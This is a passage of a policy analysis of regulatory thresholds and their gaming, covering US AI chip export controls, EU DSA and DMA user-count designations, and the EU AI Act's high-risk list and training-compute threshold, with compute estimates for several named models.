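The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users, because one reading of the parameters can then produce a token for each of them. In this simplified example, processing speed starts to limit the H20 at about 40 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 300. The H20 is even less suited to training, where a chip works on thousands of tokens at once and spends most of its time calculating. A rule based only on processing speed therefore restricted training much more than running models, and this gap mattered more as inference compute grew.

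### The 2025 licence requirement and the H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but did not change the published thresholds. Nvidia said the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect speed or a combination of them.

This was a use of designation power, which the Federal Reserve had but did not use against Silicon Valley Bank. Designation works faster than a new rule and can reach a product designed to sit just below a threshold. It is also hard for companies to plan for, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

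In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. In January a new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, provided that exporters meet certain conditions. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

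*BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl, lists the H200's TPP as 15,832 and its bandwidth as 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. As in August 2000, officials set the thresholds slightly above products they were willing to allow to be exported. The H200's TPP is more than three times the level at which the 2023 rule required a licence.

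The revised license review policy adds memory bandwidth to the test. A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth are both below set thresholds. This makes the policy harder to game than the 2022 rule, because a company can't qualify a chip by lowering one number if the other is still too high. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the presumption of denial still applies to most other controlled chips. Nvidia's B200, for example, exceeds both thresholds, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

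The conditions also restrict redesigned chips. A chip qualifies only if it was on commercial sale in the United States on 13 January 2026, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China While Privileging Domestic Investment* (2026). For each product, exporters may ship to China at most half the total processing performance they ship to American customers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* concludes that this effectively rules out chips made only for China.

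A requirement for American sales raises k, because a company that weakens a chip to suit the rule must also find American buyers for it. But the requirement applies only to chips that need a licence. A company could still design a chip for China below the 2023 thresholds, as long as it lacked the features that led to the H20 letter. Because the date is fixed, the list of eligible chips will also become more outdated every year unless BIS updates it.

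The 2026 rule does not guarantee any sales. BIS can still refuse an application, and the Chinese government can discourage or block purchases.

### Redesign and the value of delay

Critics of the controls can point out that Nvidia took about a month to respond to the 2022 rule with the A800, while BIS took a year to extend the rule to such chips. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled leading American ones on many tests, and reported training it on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Nvidia also sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped sales.

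Defenders reply that each redesigned chip was still weaker than the one it replaced. It takes about 6.7 H20s to match the processing power of one H100. A training run that takes 90 days on 10,000 H100s would take about 600 days on the same number of H20s. Finishing in 90 days would take about 67,000 H20s, before allowing for the difficulty of coordinating so many chips. Delay also matters when the technology is improving quickly. The H200 first shipped in 2024, and by the time China became eligible to buy it in 2026, its TPP was 44 percent of the B200's.

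DeepSeek's own account partly supports both sides. Its engineers set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15 percent, to move data between chips. They would have needed some of those units for this with H100s too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

The 2022 rule did little to slow training, because the H800 was nearly as good as the H100 for a team that could work around its slower connections. The 2023 rule reduced the training performance available in lawful chips by about 85 percent, though it left China with a good chip for running models. In GAO's 2006 report, the Defense Department said the older computer controls could not stop military research but could keep adversaries from getting the most efficient and reliable machines. The 2023 rule had a similar effect on AI training.

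The value of the delay also depends on what Chinese buyers could get elsewhere. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler defended the H200 sales as good for the American technology industry. Supporters of such sales argue that strict controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a protected home market.

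This argument is better supported than the similar one in 2002, when Japan was selling no comparable computers to China. Outside estimates give Huawei's Ascend 910C a TPP of roughly 12,000, five times that of the H20. But rated speed does not measure how many chips Huawei can make or how well they run. In 2002 officials accepted a forecast of foreign supply that they could have corrected with a few phone calls, so any new claim about foreign supply needs evidence of both production volume and actual performance.

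## User thresholds for large online platforms

Two EU laws use the number of people who use an online service as a proxy. This number is harder for outsiders to check than a chip's processing score, which anyone can compare with the chip's technical specifications. Usually only the company has good data on how many users it has, so it does the first count itself.

The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, deals with illegal and harmful content. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections, public health and children. They must also pay for independent audits and share data with researchers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide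 annual sales.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), from the same year, deals with competition. It covers gatekeepers, which are companies that other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers online. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of its rivals, for example, and one that runs a phone operating system must allow other companies' app stores. The law defines gatekeepers by three qualities and gives figures that stand in for each:

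| Quality | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the service available in at least three member states |
| Important gateway between businesses and customers | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
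| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

The thresholds in the Digital Markets Act create a rebuttable presumption. A company that meets them all can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper, and the Commission can designate companies that miss some of them. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a service with 46 million users cannot avoid the duties by showing that it is harmless, and the Commission cannot extend them to a dangerous service with 40 million.

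The DSA threshold is less likely to become outdated than the dollar thresholds in American banking law, because the Commission must reset it to 10 percent of the EU's population whenever that population changes by 5 percent or more.

### Who counts as a user

Under the DSA, a person who sees content on a platform at least once in a month counts as a user for that month, even without an account. Companies publish a six-month average twice a year. The choice of what to count can greatly change the total. The European Commission's list of designated services, updated in November 2026, gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. The first figure is barely above the threshold and the second is almost three times as high, although it can include several visits by the same person.

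The German fashion retailer Zalando went to court over how the Commission counted its users. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers offer goods on its site. Only the outside sellers' part is legally an online platform, because a platform carries information that other people supply. The Commission counted all of the site's users, more than 83 million a month. Zalando argued for a figure of about 30 million, based on the value of the outside sellers' sales.

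Sales are a poor measure of how many people see a seller's information. If 100 people look at an outside seller's coat and two buy it, all 100 have seen the seller's description. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled against Zalando in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), when Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, shoppers saw a single page for it and learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. Because Zalando could not tell which users had seen outside sellers' information, the Commission was entitled to assume that all of them had.

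This default is sensible because a company could otherwise stay below the threshold by not collecting the data. But it probably overcounts, and Zalando has a fair complaint about consistency. Its chief executive said the Commission had judged Zalando on visitors and other companies on users, according to Pinsent Masons. After the ruling, the company told Euronews (2025) that there was still no common counting method. Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice on six grounds, including that the lower court reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026).

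The outcome of the appeal matters because Zalando now reports 26.8 million users for outside sellers' content and 74.5 million for its own retail business. The dispute is over how to count users. The Commission's case did not depend on Zalando having changed its shop to lower the count, which would have been gaming.

### Telegram's open channels

The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million EU users in February 2024, slightly below the threshold. It later said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". After French police arrested its chief executive, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, some Commission officials questioned the company's figures and tried to check them against outside sources, according to the Irish Examiner's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million*. Telegram repeated its claim in February 2025 and gave the Commission a more detailed breakdown.

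Telegram counts only users of its open channels, which anyone can follow. The Commission treats WhatsApp the same way, leaving out private chats because the DSA's platform duties concern information that reaches the public. WhatsApp's channels averaged about 46.8 million EU users in late 2024, and the Commission designated the service in January 2026.

Large groups are harder to classify. The DSA's preamble treats a group as public if people can join automatically, but not if somebody decides whom to admit. A Telegram group can have up to 200,000 members, but if an administrator approves each one, the group might add nobody to the count. An open channel with the same audience would add everyone who read it that month. In August 2026 Austria asked the Commission to take closed groups into account, according to Anadolu's *Austria seeks stricter EU oversight of Telegram* (2026). The Commission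 was still examining Telegram's numbers at the time, and the service was not on its November list.

One company's figure of 41 million may reflect bunching below the 45 million threshold, but one case isn't enough to show a pattern. Economists could measure bunching among American banks because every bank publishes its exact assets, whereas many online services below 45 million users do not publish an exact figure. In the first round of reports in 2023, Spotify gave its number only as "less than 45 million", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation to publish*.

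The Commission can overrule a company's count. Pornhub reported 33 million users in that first round, but the Commission found that it had more than 45 million and designated it in December 2023. Its owner went to court. The large gap raises suspicion, but it could also come from a difference in method, since LinkedIn's two figures are even further apart. Telegram's case is also an open dispute over measurement, based on the public evidence. To show that Telegram gamed the threshold, the Commission would need evidence that the company had misreported its users or redesigned its service to keep them out of the count.

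### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can answer from its training or by searching the web, and OpenAI reports EU user numbers only for search. Search had 41.3 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The number was 120.4 million for the next six months, so OpenAI was evidently not holding it below the threshold.

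The Commission then took about ten months to decide how to classify the service. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that until then had contained only Google Search and Bing. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web in response to a question. The declared number of users was 159.1 million at the time. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* later gave a figure of 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

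The count leaves out people who use ChatGPT without triggering a web search. If two people ask when the polling stations close, and ChatGPT searches the web for one but answers the other from its training, only the first counts as a search user. A wrong answer could cause either of them to miss the vote. OpenAI also controls how often ChatGPT searches, so it could lower the count by changing a setting, though there is no sign of this in the rising figures.

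Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) reads the designation as covering "the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, not the part that talks". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the decision does not appear to separate search from chat, and that there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. The second reading fits better with the Commission's statement that it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems. The question remains open because the Commission had not published the decision by early November.

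### One Safari or three

A company can also lower its numbers by dividing one service into several. For example, a browser might have 50 million users on phones, 20 million on tablets and 15 million on laptops. Counted as one service, it is well above the threshold of 45 million. If each version counts separately, only the phone version crosses the threshold, and the rules for large platforms don't apply to the other two.

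Apple made an argument of this kind in 2023, when the Commission was deciding which of its services the DMA would cover. It said that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. Apple would have been a gatekeeper either way, so the argument was about how many of its products the duties would apply to.

Under an annex to the DMA, two services of the same type are distinct if people use them for different purposes. The Commission found that people use Safari for the same purpose on every device, to browse the web. It also quoted Apple's marketing line "Same Safari. Different device." It therefore treated Safari as one browser.

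The DMA also bans companies from dividing a service by any means to get around the thresholds. As with the American ban on splitting cash deposits, the purpose of the split matters. Purpose would have been hard to prove against Apple, which had offered Safari on different devices for years before the law existed. The annex avoids that problem because its functional definition only requires the Commission to look at what the service is for.

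The test still leaves room for judgement. The Commission treated the iPad's operating system, iPadOS, as separate from the iPhone's, and iPadOS alone had too few users to meet the threshold.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission used its designation power on iPadOS, opening an investigation in September 2023 and designating the system in April 2024. iPadOS had more than 11 times the required number of business users. It had close to 45 million end users, and the Commission expected that number to grow. The Commission also found that both groups were locked in. iPad owners who had bought apps for the device were unlikely to switch, and app developers needed to reach them.

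iPadOS was a fairly easy case because it missed only one threshold, and narrowly. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud computing services. User numbers are a worse guide for these services because few consumers buy cloud computing themselves, even though many of the websites they visit run on it.

The European Commission took less than eight months to designate iPadOS. It must investigate and give reasons that a court can review, whereas the American government needed only a letter to require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip. The Commission's process gives companies more warning, and a service can keep growing in the meantime.

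### Rebuttal above the threshold

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried and failed to rebut the presumption. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, so it met the financial test only through its market value. It argued that this value came mostly from its business in China, that TikTok was a challenger to larger companies, and that TikTok's users could easily use other apps as well.

The General Court rejected these arguments in July 2024. It held that ByteDance's global value and TikTok's many European users showed that the company had the means to profit from those users. TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram within a few years, and had kept growing after Instagram and YouTube copied its short-video format. ByteDance appealed, and in October 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended dismissing the appeal. The adviser said that people's use of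 other social networks does not by itself show that TikTok is not an important gateway, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. The judges, who follow such advice in about four cases out of five, were due to rule within months.

Other companies persuaded the Commission that their services were not gateways. In September 2023 it accepted this for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser, although all three met the thresholds. After longer investigations, it reached the same conclusion about Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service in February 2024, and about the social network X in October 2024.

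The same user count can justify different treatment under the two laws, as it does for Bing. Bing has 119 million monthly users in the EU, so a harmful search result could reach many people, and the DSA's strictest duties apply. But Google Search has 364 million, so a business that Bing ranks badly can still reach most customers through Google. Bing therefore has little of the power that the DMA is meant to control.

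Facebook Marketplace left the list after its owner, Meta, began to act against businesses that were selling on a service meant for private individuals. Fewer than 10,000 business users remained in 2024, and the Commission ended the designation in April 2025. Meta's actions reduced the number that the threshold measures. This was probably not gaming, because the DMA protects businesses that depend on a gatekeeper and far fewer of them now used Marketplace, though those that had to leave may not see this as a success.

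### Small services and large harms

Critics of the DSA threshold say that the number of users measures how far a harm could spread but not how likely it is. Suppose one service has 50 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, while another has 500,000 users and seriously harms one in 1,000. Each service harms 500 people. The risk to each user is a hundred times higher on the smaller service, but the strictest duties apply only to the larger one.

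*What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón, 2026) describes a network of 19 Telegram channels in 19 languages that spread propaganda in line with the Kremlin's positions. Telegram must act on reports of illegal content, but propaganda is often legal. Because Telegram reports fewer than 45 million users, it does not have to look for coordinated networks like this one or assess their risks.

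The example is better evidence of the gap in the law than of the harm. The network had just over 220,000 subscribers at its peak and fewer than 100,000 by July 2026, and the researchers think many were fake accounts. Telegram also might not have found the network even if the stricter duties had applied.

The legislators argue in the act's preamble that once a service reaches a significant share of the population, it can affect public debate and trade across the whole EU, and that its impact may be out of proportion to that of smaller services. All platforms still have to deal with reports of illegal content, with some exemptions for the smallest firms. The strictest duties are expensive, and an independent audit would be a much heavier burden on a small forum than on YouTube.

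Amazon challenged this reasoning in court. It had published a user figure above 45 million, as the General Court's *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025) records, so it disputed the threshold rule rather than the count. It argued that shops do not create the same dangers as social networks, and that online marketplaces cannot cause systemic risk because, unlike banks, they do not depend on one another. According to Stanescu's *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (2026), the court answered that the DSA addresses risks to society, which a marketplace can create on its own if it reaches enough people. The court also held that the 45 million threshold was within the legislators' discretion and not arbitrary, according to Éditions Francis Lefebvre's *Le Tribunal de l'UE valide les dispositions du DSA*.

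The ruling establishes that the EU may single out large services, but it does not explain why the Commission cannot add a small but dangerous one, as it can under the DMA. The best reason is probably that the DSA deals with speech. American officials already accuse the EU of policing opinions online. If the Commission could choose which small services to put under its strictest supervision, it could pick those whose users it dislikes. A fixed user threshold prevents that. The drawback is that Telegram's duties depend on a user count that the Commission was still checking two years after its officials first questioned it.

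## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses and its training compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two categories for dangerous AI. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. General-purpose models with systemic risk are the most powerful models behind products such as chatbots, and the main test is how much computation the developer used in training. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine that could go into many different machines.

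A small statistical model that scores borrowers can be high-risk even if training it took almost no computation, while a very large language model can pose systemic risk before anyone has used it for a sensitive purpose.

### The list of uses

Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. It names particular uses within each area, such as software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep records and ensure that people can oversee it. Outside Annex III, the high-risk category also covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts.

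The list defines high-risk systems by their use, so a provider cannot leave the category by making the model smaller or renaming it. But the act goes by the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions and advertising. A personnel manager could paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a ranking, which is the same use as a listed screening tool. The act treats a company that repurposes a system for a listed use as its provider, so the duties would fall on the manager's employer, which may not know it has them.

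### The exception in Article 6(3)

A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) gives four situations in which this can be so:

- the system does a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format;
- it improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and does not replace or influence the human judgement without proper review;
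- it prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and show it to the authorities if they ask, but it doesn't need their approval. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system later, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

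The exception does not apply to listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their performance at work, finances, health or behaviour. A tool that reformats CVs may qualify for the exception, but one that scores applicants cannot, even if a manager reads every CV afterwards. This limit should be hard to game in hiring and lending, because customers buy these tools to evaluate people.

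It does less for systems that shape a decision without evaluating anyone. If a program summarises the legal arguments in a case file for a judge, its provider could call this a preparatory task, but a summary that leaves out one side's best argument could change the judgment.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking". They expect it if providers can both choose and apply the method for measuring risk. The act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but doesn't explain how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in any official document from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

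The way probability and severity are combined can change which system ranks as riskier. Suppose one system wrongly delays a benefit payment for 1 person in 100, and another wrongly sends 1 person in 100,000 to prison. If imprisonment counts as 1,000 times as severe as the delay, multiplying probability by severity gives both systems the same score. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the act implies looking at severity first, which would put the second system well above the first. A provider of the second system would prefer to multiply, and could argue that imprisonment is only 500 times as severe as the delay, which would halve the system's score.

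The lack of a common measure of risk also makes it hard to justify adding uses to the list. The Commission must review the list every year, but it may add a use only if its risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed (European Commission, 2025). Still, a formula for risk would probably give a false impression of precision, since nobody has good data on how often most of these systems violate people's rights. The legislators could reasonably decide that hiring and policing deserve care without calculating a score for each.

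No evidence exists yet on how providers use the exception, because the high-risk duties have not started to apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### General-purpose models and the presumption at 10^25

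The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A general-purpose model is one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Because these qualities are hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

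The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP and raised the figure after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The test also has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can still qualify.

All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must keep technical documentation. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and other attacks.

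Article 51 bases this stricter category on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for danger. Because the definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, the standard rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

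A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Providers reserve computing capacity months ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its total, because later training of the same model also counts.

### Rebuttal and designation

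The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. It must show that its model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark results, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason specific to it. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of what the duties require. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

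Rebuttal could correct some of the error that arises as the threshold becomes outdated. A model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been a leading one in 2024 and an ordinary one two years later. Under the guidelines, the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold and how it compares with the best models at the time. But the provider would have to argue that its new model is well behind its competitors, which could contradict its own advertising.

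The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computation, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

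Unless the Commission designates it, a very capable model below the compute threshold can escape the duties in practice. Article 51 classifies any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only the compute threshold and a similar rule for modified models require a provider to notify it. A developer that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model as capable as those above the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission.

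### What counts as training compute

The guidelines count, as a general rule, all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The main items are these:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data for training, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
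| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger model that the new one learns from |
| | Failed experiments, and training auxiliary models that score answers |

Synthetic data is training material produced by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts toward the threshold, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. One submission in the German Bundestag's lobby register asked the EU to drop synthetic data from the count, arguing that developers cannot isolate the computation behind the part of a dataset they end up using. Counting discarded samples partly avoids that difficulty, though developers still have to track which dataset went into which model.

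The exclusion most useful to developers is for the compute used to train a larger model that a new one learns from. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It generates a trillion tokens of private text for a student with 30 billion parameters, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in all. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text takes 2 × (500 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP. Training the student takes another 2.7 × 10^24. Because the teacher's own training doesn't count, the student's total is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

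Excluding the teacher's training compute is reasonable because a student usually has weaker capabilities than its teacher, and counting the teacher's training again for every student would bring many small models into the category. But the exclusion also lets a developer give a student some of the benefit of a very large training run without counting that run toward the student's compute total. If the same company develops both models, the Commission might still treat the student as a version of the teacher, because it considers everything a provider develops from one large training run to be the same model. The guidelines don't settle which principle applies in that case.

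Providers may also report an estimate if, in their best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that actually used 1.2 × 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU relies on developers' own figures and has no independent technical way to verify them.

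### Estimates for three models

For most language models, anyone can make a rough estimate from two published numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In training, the model first processes each token, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

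Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. The guidelines also allow a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and assuming the chips achieved 40 percent of that speed, this gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates differ by about 16 percent, which is within the permitted margin.

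Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides the model into many parts and sends each token through a few of them. Only the active parameters do any calculation, so they are the ones that belong in the formula. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

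6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a third of the threshold. Counting all one trillion parameters by mistake would give about 9.3 × 10^25 and make Kimi K2 appear far above the threshold.

In February 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, reporting 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is also below the threshold, but the formula covers only the main training run. Compute used for later training and for generating private synthetic data also counts, and another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP would put GLM-5 over the threshold. Outsiders can therefore be confident about which side of the threshold Llama 3.1 405B is on, but not about GLM-5.

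Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 were both on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply with whatever duties apply to them. Kimi K2 outperforms the Llama model on many tests, although its training used about a thirteenth of the computation.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the guidelines, a company that trains an existing model further normally becomes the provider of a new model if the further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit when the original model has systemic risk also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

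For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test.

Much smaller changes can matter for safety. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning this model on even 10 million tokens would take only about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of its original training compute. The Commission reasons that the original provider should foresee changes of this size in its risk assessment. This makes sense for a company like Meta, which knows that people will fine-tune a model it offers for download. But the original provider can do little once someone has removed the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

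The rule also leaves a small gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is over the threshold. But the first developer stayed below it and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so based on compute alone, neither has to notify. The Commission could still decide that the second company had changed the model significantly, since the one-third rule is only an indication.

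### Changes and decisions by December 2026

The act's preamble describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that should change with the technology (European Commission, *Recital 111*). Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can do this without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. This is much easier than raising the $10 billion threshold for American banks, which only Congress can do. The EU threshold does not adjust automatically, though. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used for leading models doubles about every six months, and a proposal by other researchers to raise the threshold to 10^26.

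The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November 2026, after the Digital Omnibus had amended other parts of the act. By early December, there were no confirmed public reports of a designation below the threshold or a successful rebuttal. The lack of reports is weak evidence about how the two procedures work, because some exchanges between companies and the Commission are confidential.

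The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned the security of advanced models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission sent others to more than 30 companies because they had not published summaries of their training data.

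### ESM3 and the meaning of general-purpose

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models made by the American company EvolutionaryScale. A user might give it part of a protein's amino acid chain, its three-dimensional shape or its biological function, and the model fills in what is missing. Scientists can use it to look for new medicines. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) worry that someone could also use it to help make a biological weapon, and they argue that the Commission should designate it as a model with systemic risk.

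They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They point out that the act's preamble mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and that Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider. ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, but a model below the threshold can still be designated.

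However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 does not qualify as one under the current guidelines because it does not generate human language. The guidelines also exclude models that only simulate physical systems, even if training them took 10^24 FLOP.

The act is less clear than the guidelines. Its preamble says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in the usual way, should count as general. ESM3 comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, so all are large enough. It can generate new proteins, predict a protein's shape and function, and find a sequence that folds into a given shape, but these tasks are all within one field. A chess model that plays, explains openings and composes puzzles also does several things, but few people would call it general-purpose.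 The reference to biological sequences doesn't settle the question either, since a general chatbot can also read and write them.

A designation would therefore rest on a generous reading of "general", and EvolutionaryScale could challenge it in court with a good chance of success.

The case is weaker still for the version that anyone can download, which is the one Qureshi and colleagues focus on. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but they also say that it has 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual formula then gives:

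6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

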